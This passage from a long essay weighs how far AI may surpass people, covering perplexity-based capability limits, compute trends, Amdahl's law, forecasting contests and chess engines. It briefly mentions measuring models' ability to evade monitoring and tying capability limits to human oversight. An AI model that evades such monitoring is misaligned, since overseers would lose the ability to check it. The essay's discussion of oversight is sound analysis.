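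### Uneven abilities

Current models have a jagged profile, which means they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. For example, in 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few people could ever do. When the ClockBench test came out a few months later, in September, the best model read only 13% of the analog clocks correctly, while people read 89%. By the time Stanford University published its AI Index report in the spring of 2026, the best model could read about half of them.

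That is quick progress on a skill that few customers pay for, and it suggests that weaknesses often disappear once somebody measures them. This may be partly because a published failure gives developers a target. If so, well-known weaknesses will disappear faster than typical ones, and anyone who judges by a list of famous failures will underestimate the remaining gaps. Abilities that are hard to score, such as research judgment, may take longer to improve.

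Dhar and colleagues compared AI models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily get better ratings. They conclude that developers should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs instead of trying to measure its intelligence. The comparison is weaker evidence against a general factor than it looks, because voters may reward a friendly style as well as a correct answer, and a factor that accounts for most of the variance still leaves room for exceptions.

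If an AI's abilities are uneven, people can still contribute where it is weak. A machine that does nine steps of a ten-step job a thousand times better than a person still needs help if it cannot do the tenth. It no longer needs that help once it can do the tenth step or complete the job without that step.

### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people and suggested using a single number to measure this.

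The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of "I really like chocolate", where we look up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after reading the first three words. We do the same for every token in a long text and average the results:

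log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

N is the number of tokens, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens that then appear, its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

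Good prediction also lets text be stored in less space, because a well-designed code uses short symbols for likely tokens. The three tokens in the example need 1, 2 and 3 bits. Marcus Hutter, who co-developed the universal intelligence formula, has long argued that learning to compress well leads to intelligence. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about thirty public language models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as compression improved.

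Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, built on this idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that most techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. On November 22 he published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's internal code, which the models had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

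Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he did not know which ones. He proposed that companies agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and would require a company to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity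 OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's curve and called the measure an excellent research tool. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

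His main objection was that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as coding and science problems and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index shows how much this can matter. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
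|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 was 22 points ahead on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but came third on the index. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

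Kaplan also warned that companies could change the number by training a model differently or reformatting the test. A limit on pretraining could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He proposed tracking several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Other evidence supports the main objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they were almost three years apart and models became far more useful in that time. Ivanov estimated the size of the effect in 19 models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best openly available models. If that holds more widely, a cap on perplexity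 could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, because companies facing a cap would have more reason to improve everything else.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how much to rely on perplexity, but their positions are closer than they look. Pachocki had proposed "other measurements" from the start, and Kaplan had no objection to using perplexity as one of several measures.

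### Technical problems with comparing models

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Two models that both give a word a probability of 1/16 predict it equally well. But if one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16, while if the other splits it into four tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Researchers can correct for this by measuring prediction per character, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. The two companies' published figures still come from different texts in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

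The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the bend in OpenAI's curve was an artifact, and critics pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would help them predict OpenAI's code in particular. Ivanov's results make the worry about code less serious, because measuring perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture made little difference in his data.

Because log-perplexity is an average over tokens, small improvements in it can also hide large changes in what a model can do. Most tokens in a proof are easy to predict, but one wrong symbol can ruin it. If a model is nearly certain of 999 tokens and gives the decisive one a probability of only 10%, its log-perplexity for the proof is still close to zero. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, proves a related result. If a model of a common type predicts some text accurately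 and confidently, there must be another text on which it has very low perplexity but makes a mistake. Yudkowsky made a similar point about abilities when he complained that nobody had predicted which ones would appear at which level on OpenAI's chart.

Ivanov also describes an absurd way to pass the test. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z. Such a model would pass at any perplexity limit, however intelligent it was otherwise.

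### Where people fall on the scale

Limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people requires measuring both on the same scale. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tried this for text prediction in 2022. They asked people to guess the next token in passages from the web, and estimated participants' perplexity in a separate experiment. People did worse on both measures than GPT-3 Ada, a small model from 2020 that could not reliably follow a simple argument.

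Measured by perplexity, AI overtook people at predicting the next word years before it could do most office work. Almost all useful thinking was still human at that time, so perplexity would have been the wrong way to judge whether people were still needed. The participants were unfamiliar with the test and might have done better with more practice. But people rarely need to predict the exact next word, which is all a language model is trained to do in pretraining.

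Pachocki's version of the proposal largely avoids this problem because it does not need a human score. He named a range of perplexity for models and tied progress beyond a limit to people's ability to monitor them. Altman and Brockman also wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible test of control, but perplexity does not help compare models with people. Researchers would have to find out directly which models people can monitor, and then look up the perplexity of those models.

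The scale is also a poor guide to how large the gap could become, because it has a floor. Log-perplexity cannot fall below zero, and on real text it cannot even reach zero, because files contain passwords and other random strings that no mind could predict. GPT-4o scored about 0.904 on OpenAI's code, so no future model, however intelligent, could score more than about 0.904 lower.

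## What hardware and physics imply about the size of the gap

People who expect an enormous gap often start from ratios of speed, memory and energy use. These ratios make sense, unlike ratios of intelligence, and they are mostly right, but it is harder to work out what they mean for thinking.

### Neurons and chips

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the speeds of the components of brains and computers. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibers carry signals at up to 120 meters a second. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) puts signal speeds in electronic computers in the range of 10⁸ meters a second, nearly a million times as fast.

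Brains make up for slow parts by using billions of them at once. *Artificial Stupidity* (2020) gives two estimates of the brain's total processing speed. The first is that a computer would need about 10¹⁴ instructions a second to do everything a human brain does. The second, from Bostrom, is that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. By these estimates, a supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second would match between ten and ten thousand brains. That is a large advantage, but much smaller and less certain than the ten-million-fold difference in speed between the individual parts of computers and brains.

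Physics allows far more computation than the brain performs on the same power. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. At body temperature, the roughly 25 watts a human brain uses would be enough for about 8 × 10²¹ erasures a second, some 80,000 times Bostrom's figure for the brain's operations per second. One operation may involve many erasures, so the real margin is smaller, but there is no physical reason for intelligence to stop at the human level.

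Machines also have far more working memory than people. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, but they don't necessarily use every part of them well. Genewein and colleagues count very long texts among the things current models still handle poorly.

### Human behavior at ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

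An expert typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar results, so the fingers are not the main obstacle. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a champion studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects.

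Human senses collect about a billion bits a second, but behavior uses only about ten of them, or one in every hundred million. Zheng and Meister consider this ratio unexplained. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit information about as fast as the whole person, yet people pursue only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

Zheng and Meister conclude that machines will excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power doubles every two years. They predict that once the last human driver retires, engineers will rebuild roads for machines that think at thousands of bits a second, and people will need to stay off those roads. The prediction about roads is reasonable, since driving rewards quick reactions. The general conclusion needs more support, because faster hardware alone doesn't provide a method for every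 task.

The figure of 10 bits a second also measures only how quickly a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). It reflects which key a person presses, for example, but not how hard. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

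More importantly, the number of bits doesn't measure how hard they were to find or how much they are worth. A mathematician who spends a year finding out whether a conjecture is true produces a one-bit answer. In the locked archive example, the six digits a person remembers are only about 20 bits, or two seconds of communication at the human rate, yet they shorten the search enormously.

An AI does lose time when it consults people, because they are slow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI systems can already read a page in a couple of seconds. An AI working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person would lose the equivalent of 10 to 100 minutes of human work by waiting one minute for advice, so the wait would be worthwhile only if the advice saved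 more than that. Musk hopes to speed up the exchange by connecting brains directly to computers, but Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can already carry.

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks the bottleneck in human communication gives people an advantage. Because people can communicate so little of what they know, they have to form compact ideas about the world and each other. A machine that can exchange everything it knows may never need such ideas and so may never learn to form them. Models that learn from human writing seem to acquire human concepts, but it is less clear whether they can invent equally useful ones from raw data. If they can't, people could keep contributing new concepts even while machines did nearly all the work of applying them.

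### Exact copies and shared experience

Digital minds have some advantages that humans would lack however fast they thought. Genewein and colleagues point out that people can copy an AI exactly, pause it, restore it from a backup or move it to better hardware.

Copies can also share what they learn afterwards. A neural network learns through small adjustments to billions of internal numbers. If a thousand identical copies work on different problems, developers can average the adjustments and apply the result to all of them. Each copy then gains from problems it never worked on, which addresses the objection that a thousand copies know only what one of them knows. Human scientists have to put their experience into words, and their readers have to reconstruct it.

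Shared experience has limits too. Genewein and colleagues note that a learner who watches someone else make decisions can miss information it needs about cause and effect. For example, if doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who were already recovering, records of who received it may not show whether it worked. Averaging also works best when the copies are nearly identical, but such copies tend to make the same mistakes.

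All these advantages grow as computers improve. People also benefit from faster computers, but Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit more, because a person with a better computer still reads and decides at the same speed.

### Tenfold growth in effective compute

To estimate how quickly the advantages will grow, Genewein and colleagues combine three trends from roughly the past decade:

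- Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year.
- Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year.
- Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year.

Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 gives 11.25, rounded down here to 10. The combined quantity is called effective compute, the amount of older computing needed to get the same results. Growing tenfold every year for ten years would multiply it by ten billion, so for every copy of an AI that can run today, there could then be more copies than there are people.

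A ten-year extrapolation is very sensitive to the yearly growth rate. At fivefold growth a year, the total would be about ten million, a thousand times less. The investment trend in particular cannot last that long. If spending grew 2.5 times a year, it would multiply by about 9,500 in a decade, so even $100 billion a year would become several times the present output of the world economy.

Genewein and colleagues therefore also estimate that, without any growth in investment, better hardware and algorithms would still make a fixed piece of AI work about four times cheaper each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. The saving would be smaller if useful work came to require larger and larger models, as it might in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders have to keep up with each other.

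This does not mean that AI would become ten billion times as capable. If each further gain in ability requires ten times as much computing as the last, repeated tenfold growth in computing produces only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues accept that ability might grow exponentially, linearly or at some rate in between.

### Working out the human share

If the 1% in Musk's forecast refers to cognitive work and not electric power, machines would have to do the work of 99 people for every person alive. Eight billion people would then do 1% of the total, and machines would do the equivalent of 792 billion people's work.

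The table shows how quickly the share could fall after machines first do as much work as people, if machine work grows in proportion to effective compute.

| Human share | Machine work, in human equivalents | Years after equality at tenfold growth | Years after equality at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 72 billion | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 792 billion | 2.0 | 3.3 |
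| 0.1% | about 8 trillion | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Once machines do half of all cognitive work, the human share could fall below 1% within a few years. A very large number of machines as capable as an average office worker would be enough, even if none were smarter than a person.

The calculation overstates human mental work by counting babies and people who are asleep. If only a billion people did mental work, for eight hours a day, 33 billion machine units working around the clock would reduce the human share to 1%.

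Humanity's share of total computation can be a poor measure of its importance, as arithmetic shows. If everyone alive did one addition a second, humanity would do eight billion a second, while a single modern phone can do more than a trillion. The human share of the world's arithmetic has been tiny for decades, but people have remained essential because they decided what to calculate and did the work that computers could not. It is also hard to say how many people a machine with uneven abilities is equal to. A program might write a month's worth of code in an hour but be unable to do one necessary step.

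### Amdahl's law and the returns to intelligence

Faster thinking speeds up a project only to the extent that thinking is what takes the time. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument about machines with many processors. The general rule is now called Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the fraction of the original time that nobody can shorten, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments that nobody can shorten. If machines think ten times as fast as people, the project takes 1.9 years, a speedup of about 5.3 times. If they think a hundred times as fast, it takes 1.09 years, a speedup of about 9.2 times. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the year of experiments, so the speedup can't exceed ten times.

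Amodei generalizes this idea by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a project would achieve if those working on it were smarter. An air force with plenty of pilots but no spare planes gains little from another pilot. Similarly, he thinks other things will limit progress once intelligence is abundant. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, the laws of physics, and constraints from people, such as rules on clinical trials. Particle physicists, for example, already have many clever theories but lack the data to choose between them.

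A smarter researcher may loosen these limits by needing fewer experiments, running more of them at once, or replacing some with simulations. If better planning cut the year of experiments to six months, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. Amodei expects intelligence to overcome most obstacles over time, but not physical laws.

He also argues that returns are already high in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei thinks that many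 more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei's case is plausible but selective. Researchers who make one discovery also get more money and better students, which helps them make the next. The delay in developing CRISPR shows that scientists can overlook something important, but we can't infer from one example how many more discoveries are possible with existing data. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, although he rejects the idea that superintelligence would solve everything within days.

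Falling returns to intelligence limit the machines' effect, but they also make human thinking less useful. If a million brilliant machines can't make progress until an experiment finishes, neither can one more brilliant person. People could contribute more by running the equipment, supplying missing data or volunteering for a trial, none of which requires thinking better than the machines.

Amdahl's law also applies when a person is the slow step. If human review takes a tenth of a project's original time and nobody can shorten it, the project cannot become more than ten times as fast. As the project neared that limit, review would take up most of the remaining time, and the owner would save more time by removing the reviewers than by speeding up anything else. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect tasks that still require people to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure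 to automate them.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

No amount of intelligence makes every system predictable. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and starts at about a thousandth of the size that would make the forecast useless. The forecast lasts for ten doublings, or 20 days. With measurements twice as accurate, it lasts for 22 days. With measurements a thousand times as accurate, it lasts for only 40 days. Faster computing doesn't help with errors already in the measurements.

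In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people at some kinds of prediction, because the limits on them apply to any mind. In pinball, an error in the ball's measured position grows roughly fivefold each time the ball bounces off a round bumper. After about twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom grows to a couple of centimeters, and nobody can tell which bumper the ball will hit next.

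Someone who can intervene may not need a long forecast. A pinball player can catch the ball on a flipper and aim again, which removes most of the accumulated error. A fast machine could similarly make small corrections to many systems before the errors grew. Averages can also be predictable when details are not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris at noon on a particular day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

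Chaos also doesn't show that people have already reached the limit of prediction. Hurricane forecasts are a good test, because the atmosphere is chaotic and experts have spent decades improving their methods. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) found that through September 6 the model had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths this season, by up to 30% at five days. It was only about as accurate as the official forecasts at predicting storms' strength.

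An extra day of warning is valuable and shows that the older methods had room for improvement. But the gain is modest compared with a millionfold difference in signal speed, as we should expect if errors grow exponentially. The official forecasts are also not purely human, since the center has used AI models since 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. So people who could consult the model seem to have predicted storms' paths less accurately than the model alone. If so, the human marginal contribution was negative, at least for that task and part of one season.

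Computational complexity theory implies a similar limit, since for some problems a vastly faster machine can solve only slightly larger cases than a slower one. Genewein and colleagues caution that such limits usually describe the worst case, and that approximate answers are often good enough. They also point out that we can't tell from these general limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as stop aging.

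### Comparing AI with people who have tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that biology is the wrong measure of human ability. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age but can do far more, because they have better tools and knowledge. They count AI as another such tool, so they think we should compare AI with people who use technology, including AI, rather than with unaided brains.

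That comparison is sensible for judging who has power, because a government facing a dangerous AI system can use other AI systems against it. It is less useful for judging what people contribute. A person with an AI can always match it by accepting whatever it recommends, so matching it does not show that the person added anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that few real tasks leave machines as much room to surpass people as chess does. They think that in many areas most of the remaining error comes from chance, and trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

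### The contest between human and AI forecasters

AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on questions about data such as stock prices and on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above them on the market questions, by a slight margin.

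Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts came from 2024 and that the forecasters had worked mostly alone, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. The institute acknowledged that the human data was old and planned a new round for fall 2026.

Good Judgment also suspected that some AI systems were copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they received, and that none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. AI systems may therefore match superforecasters on these questions partly by staying close to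 the same price.

A more direct contest takes place on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, where ten professionals regularly compete with a team of the ten best AI systems. A negative score means the professionals won. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The latest difference is far too small to show that either side was better. The top four individual forecasters were still people, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

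AI has done better in some other contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer Metaculus Cup on August 20. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded in November that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Experts Alexander talked to still thought superforecasters were better at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

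Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has roughly held so far, because AI has caught up with the best people but not clearly passed them. That could mean both are near a ceiling, or that AI is improving fast and happens to be level with them now. Two close seasons on Metaculus are too few to tell. A ceiling would look more likely if AI scores stayed flat for several years while the models kept improving at other tasks.

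A ceiling on forecasting accuracy also wouldn't guarantee that human forecasters stay useful. If the best possible forecasts are only slightly better than a superforecaster's, no machine can gain a large lead in accuracy. But people could not improve the forecasts of a machine that had reached the ceiling, even if their own were almost as accurate. AI can also be much faster. De Neufville says that it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

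## What chess and Go show after decades of superhuman machines

AI forecasters have only recently matched the best people, so it is too early to measure what human forecasters will add once machines are far ahead. In chess and Go, machines have been far ahead for years. Chess programs, called engines, overtook the best human players in the mid-2000s, and Go programs did so in 2017. Both games have exact scores, and some chess tournaments let people use engines as much as they like.

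### Elo ratings and the size of the lead

Chess players measure strength on a scale devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A can expect half the points if the ratings are equal, 24% if B is rated 200 points higher, and 9% if B is rated 400 points higher. With an 800-point gap, the exponent is 2, so A's expected score is 1/101, or about 1%. That could mean one win or two draws in a hundred games.

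After each game, both players' ratings change according to how far the result differed from the prediction. For top players, the international chess federation multiplies the difference by ten. A player rated 2804 who draws against one rated 2604 scores 0.5 instead of the expected 0.76, and so loses 2.6 points.

A beginner has a rating of around 800. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen has the highest human rating in December 2026, at 2804, which is his lowest since 2010. His 2014 peak of 2882 is still the human record. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests engines against each other, rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its May blitz list. Under the Elo formula, the 988-point gap means Carlsen would be expected to score about a third of a point per hundred games, equivalent to one draw and 149 losses in 150 games.

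That prediction is rough because the two ratings come from separate pools. Carlsen earns his in long games against people, while the engines play short games against other engines. Ratings depend only on results within a pool. If CCRL added 500 points to every engine on its list, the formula would predict the same scores between them. The group also keeps a list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4093 on that list in September, but this doesn't mean engines are 300 points better at Fischer random than at ordinary chess.

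Unlike scales of general intelligence, Elo ratings have fixed units within a pool of players, since a 100-point gap predicts the same score anywhere on the list. But Elo has no meaningful zero, so it can't show that one player is twice as good as another. It also measures results, and a small difference in the quality of moves can produce a large difference in results. For example, a grandmaster might play forty moves as good as the engine's and still lose because of one mistake on the next move.

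### How long machines took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point on the scale of possible minds, so on his view machines should pass through the human range very quickly. AI Impacts has collected dates that can be used to test this in particular games. The table combines dates from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), and from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

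| Game | Beginner level | Better than the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |

In the computer game StarCraft, programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to strong professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

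The early dates are uncertain. The chess date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments. The later dates are firmer. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating, so AI Impacts uses 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list but puts the crossing in 2005, with the engine Shredder. It also reports that the best rating in 1984 was only 1631.

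On these figures, engines gained about 2,100 points in the 49 years before 2006, or 43 points a year. Between 2006 and 2020, the best rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 to 3558, or 47 points a year. So engines took decades to cross the human range in chess, longer than Yudkowsky's scale would suggest. But they didn't slow down when they reached the top of it, which supports his view that there is no particular reason for machines to stop improving just past the best human.

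The range from beginner to champion differs somewhat from the one Yudkowsky had in mind, because he was comparing brains and much of the gap between players comes from practice. Someone who learned the rules last week may have as good a brain as a club player who has studied for twenty years. If we counted only people who had trained hard, the human range would be narrower and machines would have crossed it faster. In Go, machines crossed the last part of the range very quickly. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on equal terms. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his time, by four games to one the following March, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

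AI has also crossed the range of human ability faster in recent years. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Margondai, Rader and colleagues reviewed results from 2023 to 2026 in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) and found that AI systems had repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. In late 2023, for example, the best model scored 39% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while specialists with doctorates scored 65%. About a year later, the best models outscored the specialists.

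We can't directly compare one to two years with the 49 years in chess, because Margondai and colleagues start counting when a model is already well past beginner level, scoring 39% on questions that most people couldn't answer. They also limit their finding to bounded tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Even so, the recent record fits Yudkowsky's prediction of a fast crossing better than the record of board games does. One likely reason is that companies now spend enormous sums on general models, whereas a few small teams with ordinary computers produced most of the progress in chess.

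In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) disputed the reasoning behind the scale. She argued that even if all human brains have nearly the same design, the most intelligent people may simply have better copies of it, with fewer things wrong with them.

She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. An enthusiast whose homemade car is almost as fast as the slowest of them might still be far from catching up with the rest. The slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair, while the homemade car needs two centuries of engineering. Similarly, harmful mutations could make people differ widely in intelligence, no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. We can therefore infer little from the similarity of human brains about how quickly AI will cross the human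 range.

A reader of Grace's essay asked whether computers might also quickly become better instances of one design. Grace answered that this would be odd, because the best existing AI is by definition the best instance anyone has built. Her answer was reasonable in 2015 but is much less convincing now, because developers have since made much of their progress by training larger versions of roughly the same kind of network on more text, which is close to what the reader suggested. Grace's argument still removes one reason to expect a fast crossing, but it isn't evidence for a slow one.

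### What people added to chess engines

For some years after chess engines became stronger than people, a person working with an engine was stronger than an engine alone. In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

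In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and machines. The chess supercomputer Hydra, playing alone, did poorly against strong players with ordinary laptops. Two American amateurs with three computers won, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they directed the machines. People with machines clearly did better than machines alone, or P(AI+H) > P(AI) in the notation of the human marginal contribution test, and the people who added most were not the best chess players.

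In correspondence chess, players send each other their moves over months or years, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use any engine they like. Jon Edwards won the ICCF's 32nd world championship, which began in 2020. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to find good moves that engines missed.

In one game, Edwards reached a position that a well-known opening book had analyzed. The book and the engines of the time recommended castling because White would come out a pawn ahead. But the resulting endgame was a certain draw, since Black could block the pawn for good. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win, though the win was too many moves away for the engines to find.

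In a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards found a new twelfth move. It seems at first to lose a piece, and an engine that searches only a few moves ahead evaluates it the same way. Four moves later, however, White has a winning bishop sacrifice. Edwards had the idea and used a computer to confirm it. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position a month after the game ended and played a different move.

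In both games, Edwards contributed by choosing where the engine should look. Possible continuations multiply too fast for any engine to examine them all, so a hint about a promising one greatly shortens the search, as the six remembered digits did for the archive's code. *A Top Corrspondence Player Reveals His Secrets* (2025) describes his method similarly. He collected opening ideas from a large database, had the engine examine dozens of lines in games where he was slightly ahead, and spent no time on positions the engine evaluated as exactly equal.

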